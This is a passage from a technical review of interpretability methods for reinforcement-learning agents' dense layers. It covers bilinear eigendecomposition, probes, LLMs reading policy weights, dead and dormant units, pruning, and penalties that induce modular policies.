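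The researchers then decomposed the maze agent's dense layer for each action. Many eigenvalues were large enough to matter, and one positive eigenvalue was far larger than the rest. When they kept only the top eigenvector for each action, the agent still solved nearly 100% of mazes.

A bilinear layer of the standard IMPALA size, with 2,048 inputs and 256 units, has 1,048,576 weights. One eigenvector for each of 15 action outputs takes only 30,720 numbers, about 3% as many.

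The paper's ablation experiments were small, however, with 20 fixed mazes and at most 200 steps for each. An agent that solves 86% of mazes in the long run would solve all 20 about 5% of the time. Checking only whether the agent succeeds within 200 steps can also miss substantial damage. When the researchers removed the whole last bilinear convolution, the agent still solved the mazes but took more steps on average. Counting steps would therefore be a more sensitive test of the dense layer too. The mazes were not trivial, though, since the agent ran out of time when the researchers removed all the bilinear convolutions.

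The researchers also found that keeping two eigenvectors for every convolutional channel fully restored the agent's performance. This was guaranteed, because a single channel is a product of two weighted sums and so has only two nonzero eigenvalues. They considered single channels an uninformative basis for this reason. The dense-layer result, by contrast, is a real finding because each action had many eigenvalues that could be removed.

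### Why one eigenvector per action can be enough

An invented example shows how an agent can keep playing well when most of the decomposition is gone. Suppose the dense layer receives d, the number of squares by which the cheese is to the right of the mouse, along with a constant 1. Let the logit for "right" be d and the logit for "left" be −d. Since d is d times 1,

d = ¼(d + 1)² − ¼(d − 1)²

"Right" has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of the same size, and "left" has the same two eigenvectors with the signs swapped. Keeping only the positive one for each action gives these logits:

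| d | Right, complete | Left, complete | Right, one eigenvector | Left, one eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The better move has the higher logit in every row. The gap between the logits has halved, so the mouse goes the wrong way more often but still usually goes the right way.

The remaining eigenvector for "right", however, responds to cheese on either side. It contributes 1 when the cheese is one square to the right and also when it is three squares to the left. The frames that activate it most could therefore include distant cheese on both sides. Which side the cheese is on only becomes clear from comparing the two actions.

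The top eigenvectors of the real agent may also share a large component, which would cancel in the softmax. They can't all be identical with equal eigenvalues, because then the dense layer would raise every logit equally and the mouse couldn't navigate. Centring the action rows before decomposing the layer would remove the shared component, much as Pearce and colleagues used the difference between "true" and "false". The eigenvectors would have to be recomputed from the centred rows, since the eigenvectors of a difference between two matrices are not the differences between their eigenvectors.

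### Reading the eigenvectors

Oozeer and colleagues found it hard to interpret the agent's eigenvectors from the weights alone, and looking at the frames that activated each one most strongly usually didn't help. One eigenvector per action was enough to solve mazes, but they could not say what those eigenvectors represented.

The squares may be part of the reason, since frames with opposite inputs can activate the same eigenvector equally. Pearce and colleagues point out that eigenvectors must be perpendicular but the features a network uses need not be, so one eigenvector may combine several features. They expected this to cause more trouble when many eigenvalues are large, as in the maze agent.

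Ranking eigenvectors by eigenvalue can also mislead, because eigenvalues are computed from the weights alone and don't depend on which inputs occur in play. Suppose one eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 5 and its pattern has an average squared strength of 0.1 in real frames, while another has an eigenvalue of 1 and an average squared strength of 4. On average, the first adds 0.5 to the logit and the second adds 4. Multiplying each eigenvalue by the average squared strength would give a more useful ranking, but it requires recorded frames. Even an eigenvector with a large average contribution may have little effect on behaviour if that contribution barely changes from frame to frame.

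For a maze agent, one could place the mouse on each free square in turn and record eₖ·x before squaring removes its sign. If an eigenvector for "up" responds to a direction signal like channel 121 in the ReLU maze agent, eₖ·x should be large mainly where the next step is up. One could then test whether the eigenvector has the expected effect by removing it at those squares and measuring the change in the action probabilities.

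### Decomposing a probe

A linear probe also gives a meaningful output direction, so the same method can show how a layer produces what the probe detects. Oozeer and colleagues applied this to the convolutions. They took a probe for cheese at one position and arranged its weights in a table of channels by positions. Singular value decomposition split the table into a sum of simpler tables, each combining one mixture of channels with one map of positions. The largest component explained 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it took 16 components to explain 90%.

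They decomposed the preceding bilinear convolution for the largest component. The top positive eigenvector responded to many parts of the maze but most strongly to the cheese. The top negative one subtracted much of the response to everything else without cancelling the response to the cheese. Together they formed a cheese detector, another case where two eigenvectors make sense only as a pair. The ablation experiments removed eigenvectors by rank rather than by their connection to the cheese, so they don't show whether the mouse relies on this detector.

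The probe scores are much less informative about the dense layer. F1 rises from 68% in the dense layer to 81% at the logits, but as with the Heist probes, this probably reflects how the probes were trained. The logits are weighted sums of the dense activations, so they contain no information that the dense layer lacks.

The probe on the value had an F1 of 2.73%. With equal numbers of mazes with and without cheese, this means the probe found only about 1.4% of the cheese and answered "no" almost every time. The low score reflects the probe's default answer, so the value could still contain some information about the cheese.

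One could also apply the eigendecomposition to the dense-layer probe, using its weights as u. That would show which patterns in the last convolutional grid the probe responds to. If those patterns were unrelated to the cheese's location, that would be further evidence that the probe is badly fitted.

### Limits of changing the architecture

The decomposition can't be applied directly to the CoinRun agent or the original maze agent, because both have ReLUs. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier account of the method, acknowledges this limitation and suggests converting existing language models by further training. Pearce and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, whose gated layers multiply two weighted sums after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. They gradually removed that function. After 400 million tokens of training, the model's prediction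 error was about 0.05 higher than that of a model trained equally long without the change.

A ReLU layer has no second weighted sum, so converting the CoinRun agent would require adding one. Even if the converted agent played equally well, it might choose its actions differently, and its eigenvectors would describe the new agent rather than the original.

Bilinear layers may also reduce performance somewhat. In Pearce and colleagues' small language models, bilinear layers needed about 6% more data than the best gated layers but did equally well for the same training time. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers sometimes lag behind other gated layers, and proposes an activation function meant to close the gap while keeping the weights interpretable. Oozeer and colleagues found no loss of reward with bilinear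 layers, but they tested only one network design, on easy levels.

The exact description also covers only one layer at a time. With two bilinear layers in a row, the output depends on products of four inputs, and with three layers, on products of eight. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the decomposition to several layers and finds simple structure in small models, but predicts that deeper ones will be harder to interpret fully. Max pooling in the maze agent's convolutional blocks is a further complication because it is not a product of inputs.

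### Other weight-based work on agents

Most later work on bilinear networks has studied classifiers and language models. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), for example, uses language models in which even the attention layers consist of products. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) trains a "bilinear" agent, a simulated four-legged robot, but uses the word in a different sense. The agent's policy and value share a set of factors that adjust its behaviour to a new target direction. The study doesn't decompose a trained dense layer into eigenvectors.

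Researchers have also used weights to understand agents with ordinary layers. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a Sokoban agent failed on a 40 × 40 level because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Adjusting the weights that extend the plan let it spread further, and the agent solved the level. Those weights were convolutional kernels, so the result doesn't help with dense layers.

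In November 2026, several groups studied whether large language models could read the weights of small dense policy networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) repeated an experiment from MIT with agents that had learned simple board-like games through PPO. Each agent had two hidden layers of 32 units and received a 10 × 10 grid with labelled channels. Given only the weights and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the correct game in all 12 attempts. After the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance.

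Most of the information came from the first layer. Input positions that were never active in training kept their small starting weights, so a heatmap of weight sizes showed where each kind of object had appeared. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. In a whack-a-mole game, it found the nine holes but didn't work out that the "no-op" action hits the moles. Given an agent that had trained briefly and used only six of the holes, Astra found exactly those six.

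*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) removed the spatial layout by using Atari agents that received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of a picture. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway but never for Ms. Pac-Man. Its correct answers combined the output weights with the few memory bytes that had the largest input weights. For Pong and Breakout, it also relied on remembering what those bytes represent in the real games. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found a similar reliance on prior knowledge with image classifiers. After Ahmed reordered the outputs of one network, Claude still grouped the vehicle classes together but gave them the wrong names. These results concern task recognition, which doesn't require understanding how the hidden units compute an action.

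Goworek and colleagues obtained a complete account of one ReLU policy, a Breakout network whose weights Astra had written directly instead of training them. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas nearly all the weights were nonzero in a comparable network trained with PPO. Claude Opus 5.5 and another instance of Astra each translated the network back into a Python program, and both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network used two units to track the ball's direction and four to predict where it would land. A dense layer with ReLUs can therefore be fully readable when it has few connections and its units act as clear on/off switches.

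## Atari and MiniGrid agents whose dense layers are sparse

The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote directly was readable partly because few of its weights were nonzero. Training can also leave a dense layer with few working parts, either as a side effect or because researchers penalise or remove weights. A layer with three working units should be easier to study than one with 256, though researchers still have to work out what each unit does.

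### Few active units behind frozen convolutions

Norton trained agents on four Atari games, keeping their three convolutional layers fixed at random weights. These layers turn four stacked greyscale frames into 64 channels of 7 × 7 numbers, which are flattened into a list of 3,136. PPO trained only the two dense layers that follow, each with 64 ReLU units, and the policy and value heads. For comparison, Norton also trained agents whose convolutional layers learned as usual.

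A unit counted as active if its average activation over the recorded frames was above 0.01. The table gives the number of active units, out of 64, in the first dense layer. Sticky actions are a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so the agent can't rely on a memorised sequence:

| Game | Frozen convolutions | Trained convolutions |
|---|---|---|
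| Pong, no sticky actions | 3–8 | 58–64 |
| Pong, sticky actions introduced gradually | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Breakout | 17–26 | 51–59 |
| Space Invaders, sticky actions | 42 | 61 |
| Freeway | 2–5 | 49–64 |

The study's headline figure for Pong without sticky actions is 1 to 3 active units, but its detailed results list five such agents with 3 to 8 active units. The agents with only one or two active units trained with sticky actions and played badly, scoring between −0.9 and −11.5 on a scale from −21 to +21. The Freeway row leaves out several agents whose active units did not matter.

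The number of active units did not grow in proportion to the layer's width. Frozen Pong agents had 5 active units in a layer of 32, between 3 and 8 in a layer of 64, and 5 and 14 in two layers of 128. Norton estimated that Pong has about five variables that matter for play, Breakout about 20 and Space Invaders more than 40, and concluded that the number of active units tracks a game's complexity. A follow-up study in November 2026 withdrew that conclusion because screen brightness explained much of the pattern.

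### What the ablations can show

Norton tested the active units by setting them all to zero and letting the agent play. Every Pong agent then scored −21, the lowest possible score. The scores of three frozen Breakout agents fell from between 221 and 351 to about 2. Setting the inactive units to zero instead made little difference. One Pong agent with three active units scored +14.8 without the other 61, compared with +15.2 before.

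Pong agents with trained convolutions also fell to −21, but we can learn very little about them from this result. All 64 of their units were active, so the test deleted the entire layer. The second dense layer then received only zeros, so its outputs were constants set by its biases, and the agent chose the same action in every frame.

The removal test is not much more informative for the frozen agents. Their inactive units output almost nothing, so removing the active ones also removes nearly all of the layer's output. No connection bypasses this layer, so the test mainly shows whether the agent has to react to the screen at all. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken crosses a road, pressing "up" in every frame earns about 65% of the best possible score. One frozen Freeway agent had no active units in either dense layer and still scored 21.1, and several others kept their scores when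 Norton removed their active units.

Removing the inactive units gives a more useful result, because it shows that researchers studying these Pong agents can ignore most of the layer. For an agent with 64 active units, they could remove them one at a time, or in random groups of increasing size, and record which removals change the agent's play.

The same difficulty affects Norton's claim that the bottleneck forms before the agent can play. The evidence is that removing the active units gave a score of −21 at all 47 checkpoints saved from three frozen Pong agents, starting at 5 million steps. But at 5 million steps, two of the three agents scored −21 even when intact, so removing units could not have lowered their scores. The counts of active units are better evidence, because they settled at 11, 7 and 5 within 15 to 30 million steps, and the agents' scores rose above zero 35 to 105 million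 steps later.

Of those three agents, the one with 5 active units finished at +14.1, and the ones with 7 and 11 reached +18.4 and +18.7. Five active units still seem to be enough for expert play, since agents with 5 reached maximum scores of +19.1 and +20.7 in the experiments on layer width.

### The participation ratio

Counting active units does not show whether they do different things, since ten units could all rise and fall together. Norton therefore also measured the participation ratio of the second dense layer's outputs. It starts from the eigenvalues λ of their covariance matrix, which give the variance along each of a set of perpendicular directions:

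PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. It is less than 3, even though three directions carry some variance, because one of them carries most of it.

A layer's participation ratio can exceed the number of independent values the layer depends on. The Pong agent with 5 active units in its first dense layer had a participation ratio of 9.6 in its second, although the second layer received almost no input beyond those five numbers. ReLUs make this possible. Suppose a number x is equally often −1, 0 or 1, and two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1/3 and 1/9, so their participation ratio is 1.6, even though both units depend only on x.

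In Breakout, the number of active units distinguished the two kinds of agent much more consistently than the ratio did, because the ratio changed with sticky actions and the number of test episodes. With sticky actions, three frozen agents trained under those conditions had an average ratio of 14.4, while an ordinary agent, with trained convolutions and 51 active units, had a ratio of 3.6. On its own, this gap would mean that the frozen agents used few units in varied ways and the ordinary agent used many redundant ones. But without sticky actions, the ordinary agent's ratio was 8.9, close to the average of 9.5 for three frozen agents trained without them. An earlier measurement of the ordinary agent with sticky actions, based on 30 episodes instead of 100, gave 9.6.

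### A Pong agent with three active units

One frozen Pong agent had only three active units in its first dense layer, numbers 42, 47 and 54, and its score reached +19.2. Norton measured how well each unit distinguished between going up, going down and staying still, and how closely it followed the value estimate V. The Fisher ratio in the table is high when a unit's average activation differs between actions by a lot compared with how much it varies within each action. R² here measures how well a straight line predicts V from the unit:

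| Unit | Fisher ratio for actions | Correlation with V | R² for V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 | 0.264 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 | 0.077 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 | 0.267 |
| All three, nonlinear network | – | – | 0.993 |

Norton concluded that units 42 and 47 mainly support the choice of action and that unit 54 encodes value. The figures only partly support this division, because unit 42 follows the value as closely as unit 54 does and so seems to serve both purposes. Unit 54 is distinct because it carries so little information about the action.

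The R² of 0.993 mainly confirms that the other 61 units contribute little. It does not show that the three units were specialised either. The value head receives its input through the second dense layer, which depends almost entirely on these three units. If V is the value head's own output, it is therefore nearly a fixed function of three numbers, which a flexible enough network should be able to learn.

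An ablation gives stronger evidence against the division. Setting unit 54 to zero lowered the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton explains the drop by saying the shared units must serve both heads. Removing a unit that affected only the value could not change the score, so unit 54 must also affect the policy.

An invented example shows how this is compatible with a Fisher ratio near zero. Suppose the agent should go up whenever one unit, a, is higher than another unit, c:

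| a | c | a − c | Correct move | Move if c is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | up | up |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | down | down |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | up | up |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | down | up |

The average of c is 2 for both moves, so c has a Fisher ratio of zero. Yet the agent needs c to interpret a, because when a is 2, the correct move is up in the first row and down in the last. Unit 54 could provide a baseline of this kind for units 42 and 47. One could test this by holding those two units fixed, varying unit 54 over its normal range, and recording when the chosen action changes.

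In the space of the three units, the average activation for "up" is 127.3 away from the average for "down" and 107.2 from that for staying still, while the averages for "down" and staying still are only 20.5 apart. Much of what the units represent may therefore be whether to go up.

The incoming weights would be difficult to interpret even with only three units. Each unit has 3,136 weights, and each weight applies to the output of a random, untrained filter. This makes a frozen agent's weights harder to interpret than those of an ordinary agent, whose convolutional channels may detect recognisable objects. It would be easier to plot each unit's activation against the positions of the ball and paddle. Pong has so few moving objects that a handful of plots might show what each unit computes.

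### Why most of the units died

In the follow-up, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Norton traced much of the sparsity to how far the layer's inputs are from zero. Suppose a unit has one input that is always either 9 or 11, a weight of −0.5 and no bias. Before the ReLU it computes −4.5 or −5.5, so it always outputs zero. It therefore gets no training signal, so its weight stops changing and the unit is dead. Subtracting the average input, 10, makes the input −1 or 1, and the unit is then on half the time.

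The study measures this with the offset, the length of the average input vector divided by the square root of the inputs' total variance. In the example, the offset is 10 before the subtraction and 0 after it. Pong has a large offset because most of its screen is a bright background that never changes. Random convolutions leave the offset roughly unchanged. The median offset after the convolutions was 27.5 in Pong, 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. Games with larger offsets had fewer active units.

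To test whether the offset was the cause, Norton subtracted the average Pong screen from every frame and changed nothing else. With the same six sets of random convolutions, the number of live units in the first dense layer rose from 3–6 to 59–63. Here a unit counted as live if it was on for at least 1% of the frames. By the earlier rule based on average activation, the new counts were 38–53. Norton also tried shifting the output of the convolutions by a fixed amount without altering the screens. Lowering the offset this way left 56–63 units live, and raising it left 2 or 3.

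The agents also learned much faster with the average screen subtracted. All of them reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none of the agents with unaltered screens reached it in 50 million. In Breakout, the subtraction raised the median number of active units from 16 to 27 but did not clearly improve the scores.

The size of the training steps may also matter. With the Adam optimiser, a single step changes each weight by at most about the learning rate, here 0.00025. If each input is about 1 and all the weight changes push in the same direction, one step can move the weighted sum of a unit with 3,136 inputs by 0.78, but that of a unit with 64 inputs by only 0.016. Consistent with this, Breakout agents lost a median of 75% of the units in the first dense layer and 27% in the second, although another explanation would also account for the larger loss in the first layer.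 When Norton divided the first layer's learning rate by 49, more units survived but the agents scored lower.

These results greatly weaken the original argument about complexity. Pong is the same game whether an agent ends up with 3 live units or 60, so having few live units doesn't mean the task needs only that many. The evidence is limited, though, because most settings had one run per set of convolutions, changing the offset also changed the overall size of the inputs, and Norton did not repeat the ablations on these Pong agents.

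Ordinary agents are less likely to become this sparse because their convolutions can adapt. Norton found that trained convolutions lowered their offset early in training, which may be one reason nearly all the dense units in those agents stayed active. The mechanism could still have some effect. The CoinRun agent's flattened list has 512 numbers. If a ReLU comes before the flattening, none of them is negative, so their average is probably well above zero. Measuring the offset would take one pass over recorded frames and would help explain any dead units.

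### Dormant units and pruning in ordinary agents

Agents with trained convolutions do lose some units, as Trumpp's group found in the dense layer of the IMPALA network. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) defined a unit's score as its average activation divided by the average for its layer, and called it dormant if the score was at or below a threshold τ. If four units have average activations of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1, the layer's average is 2 and the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05. With τ = 0.1, only the last unit is dormant, though all four would count as active by the 0.01 rule used for the frozen agents.

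The researchers mostly studied DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action instead of a policy. The share of dormant units grew steadily during training. Changing targets seemed to be the main cause. In reinforcement learning, the targets keep changing because they depend on the agent's own estimates. When the researchers trained an image classifier, the number of dormant units fell with fixed labels but rose when they reshuffled the labels during training.

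Removing dormant units as they appeared did not affect the agent's performance. This is the most useful finding for interpretability, because a researcher who wants to explain a trained dense layer could find these units first and exclude them. Excluding them would not be safe for a network that will keep learning. Sokar and colleagues found that a network with many dormant units learned a new target less well than a fresh network did, and that periodically giving dormant units new incoming weights improved agents' scores.

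Later studies questioned how useful the count of dormant units is for assessing an agent. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that in modern architectures a unit's activation often doesn't reflect its ability to learn, and proposes measuring gradients instead. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reports that, in multi-agent games, methods for repairing networks worked better when they selected units by a criterion other than dormancy. *Reward Inflation* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewards gradually increased during training. The setting with the fewest dormant units gave the worst overall result.

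Pruning removes individual weights instead of whole units. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, removed the smallest weights bit by bit between 20% and 80% of the way through training. If s is the final share of weights to remove and u runs from 0 to 1 over that period, the share removed so far is

s · (1 − (1 − u)³)

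With s = 0.95, the network has lost about 83% of its weights halfway through the pruning period. DQN agents with an IMPALA network three times the usual width performed 33% better after losing 90% or 95% of their weights, and did no worse after losing 99%. With DQN's original, smaller convolutional network, pruning brought little improvement.

A pruned dense layer could be much easier to interpret. If the first dense layer of the CoinRun agent kept 5% of its weights, spread evenly, each unit would have about 26 inputs instead of 512. But Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied performance and training stability, not what the remaining weights compute. Their main results come from agents that learn action values. Their PPO tests used simulated robots and networks made only of dense layers, and pruning made no real difference to performance. Those networks were five times the usual width, so even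 removing 99% of the weights did little harm.

Good performance after pruning also doesn't mean that the surviving connections are the only ones that would work. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) removed randomly chosen weights before training. On difficult simulated movement tasks, large networks of about 109 million parameters earned up to 40% more reward when they were sparse, while networks of the default size, about 4.5 million parameters, performed much worse at high sparsity. Because the removal was random, the pattern of surviving connections contains no information about the task, and only the trained weights on those connections could.

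### Training a policy to form modules

One can train a network in a way that encourages visible structure, instead of removing connections and hoping for a readable result. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* for agents in small grid worlds based on MiniGrid, a collection of simple navigation tasks. In one task, the agent must reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. Another has the same rules on a three-dimensional 3 × 3 × 2 grid. In the third, the agent must go to the correct one of two keys.

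These agents receive the coordinates of each object relative to their own position instead of images, so the meaning of every input is known. The policy and value networks are separate and have no convolutions. Each has two hidden dense layers of 32 units, and the researchers trained both with PPO. They changed the training of only the policy network, so every unit they studied belongs to that network.

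They gave each unit a position on a line between 0 and 1 within its layer and placed neighbouring layers one unit of distance apart. For every weight w, training then added a penalty of

λ · log((d − 0.95)·|w| + 1)

where d is the distance between the two units that the weight connects and λ sets the overall strength. The distance ranges from 1 to about 1.41. Leaving λ aside, a weight of 2 costs 0.10 at the shortest distance and 0.66 at the longest, so long connections are nearly seven times as expensive. The logarithm favours a few large weights over many small ones. At the longest distance, for example, two weights of 1 cost 0.76 in total, more than a single weight of 2.

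During training, the algorithm also regularly swapped the positions of units in the same layer when this lowered the penalty by shortening the strongest connections. These swaps don't change what the network computes. After 4 million frames, the researchers removed every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, then trained the network for another 2 million frames without the penalty.

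As the penalty increased, the policy networks separated into groups of units with few connections between them. The inputs and outputs also moved, so that horizontal coordinates ended up near the outputs for left and right, and vertical coordinates near those for up and down. In the key task, both groups kept using the input that identifies the correct key, since the agent needs it to choose a direction on either axis.

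### Finding the modules automatically

The researchers wanted to find these groups with an algorithm rather than by inspecting a diagram. They started from the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into groups whose internal connections are stronger than expected by chance. It works poorly on neural networks. Units in a dense network connect only to neighbouring layers, so the algorithm tends to split a module that spans several layers. It can also group many units together because they use the same input.

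Their extended version initially leaves out the inputs, then adds each one to the group with which it has the strongest connections. It also makes a second grouping of units whose activations rise and fall together. It then merges neighbouring groups from the first grouping as long as this improves the sum of two scores. The first score is isolation, the share of a group's total connection strength that stays inside it. If a group's internal connection strengths add up to 9 and those to other groups add up to 1, its isolation is 0.9. The second score measures how well the grouping by weights agrees with the grouping by activations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

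Averaged over all three tasks, the extended Louvain algorithm's isolation score rose from 0.78 under a weak penalty to 0.95 under a strong one, and its agreement score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. The standard Louvain algorithm reached only 0.80 and 0.38 under the strong penalty. This comparison favours the extended version, because it chooses merges that raise these two scores. The rise with the penalty is more convincing, because the same algorithm produced the scores at both penalty strengths.

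### Editing the modules

To find out what each module did, Soligo and colleagues replaced all its parameters with −50 and ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. The table shows how often the agent moved along the module's axis, as a share of all its moves, and how often it succeeded. The intact three-dimensional network succeeded in 77% of episodes, the key network with a strong penalty in 94%, and the one with a weak penalty in 99%:

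| Network | Axis of edited module | Moves on that axis, before | After | Success after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional obstacles | Forward/backward | 36.1% | 6.3% | 40% |
| Three-dimensional obstacles | Left/right | 42.6% | 6.2% | 45% |
| Three-dimensional obstacles | Up/down | 21.3% | 6.0% | 53% |
| Key task, strong penalty | Up/down | 51.0% | 2.4% | 35% |
| Key task, strong penalty | Left/right | 49.0% | 3.0% | 39% |
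| Key task, weak penalty | Up/down | 50.1% | 4.8% | 40% |
| Key task, weak penalty | Left/right | 49.9% | 28.0% | 16% |

In six of the seven cases, the agent almost stopped moving along one axis and continued to move along the others. The exception came from a network with a weak penalty, whose modules were less separate. Editing its left/right module reduced moves on that axis by less than half but lowered the success rate the most.

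The edit is blunt, however, because a module for up and down includes the connections to the "up" and "down" outputs. Making those connections very negative would probably suppress both actions, whatever the module's hidden units had computed. The table therefore shows clearly which actions each module controls, but gives less evidence of how the module chooses between them. Reversing the sign of every parameter gives a little more evidence about that choice. It reduced success in the three-dimensional task to between 9% and 39%, and the agents tended to move the wrong way instead of staying off the axis. This suggests that the modules had carried information about which way to go.

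Soligo and colleagues also point out that the remaining modules did not cause more failures per move after an edit. This is weak evidence that those modules still made good decisions, because the edited agents took many more moves per episode, which lowers that rate. Copying in a module's activations from another situation would be a better test. For example, if the goal moved from left to right, swapping only the left/right module's activations should reverse the horizontal move and leave the vertical preference unchanged. The researchers suggest that changing activations may give better insights than changing parameters, especially in networks whose modules are less independent.

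### The cost of a readable policy

At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average success fell by 11.4% in the obstacle task, 12.5% in its three-dimensional version and 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer. The networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

Performance drops partly because the penalty changes what the policy does. As the penalty increased in the obstacle tasks, the networks gave more weight to the goal and less to the obstacles, and under very strong penalties they used only the goal's coordinates. The resulting diagram is easy to read partly because the agent no longer does the harder part of the task. A modular agent, like a bilinear one, is a new agent, so its structure may differ from that of an agent trained without the penalty.

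Soligo and colleagues also applied the penalty to Pong, with little loss of performance. The agent received six numbers (the heights of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball) and had two hidden layers of 16 units. Since the paddle moves along only one axis, a single module formed. A network could keep only 37 of its 435 parameters and still win every game.

The small networks scored perfectly, but their strong connections to the height of the opponent's paddle revealed a flaw. The opponent always tries to line its paddle up with the ball, so an agent can do well by watching the opponent, but it would fail against an opponent that played differently. Earlier work with another kind of interpretable agent had found the same flaw. The researchers then trained new agents without the opponent's paddle height as an input, and these could still win every game, though their scores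 varied more.

Researchers could spot the flaw in the weights because the input was labeled. In an agent that plays from images, the same connection would lead back to one position in one channel of the last convolutional layer's output, and they would first have to work out that the channel tracked the opponent's paddle.
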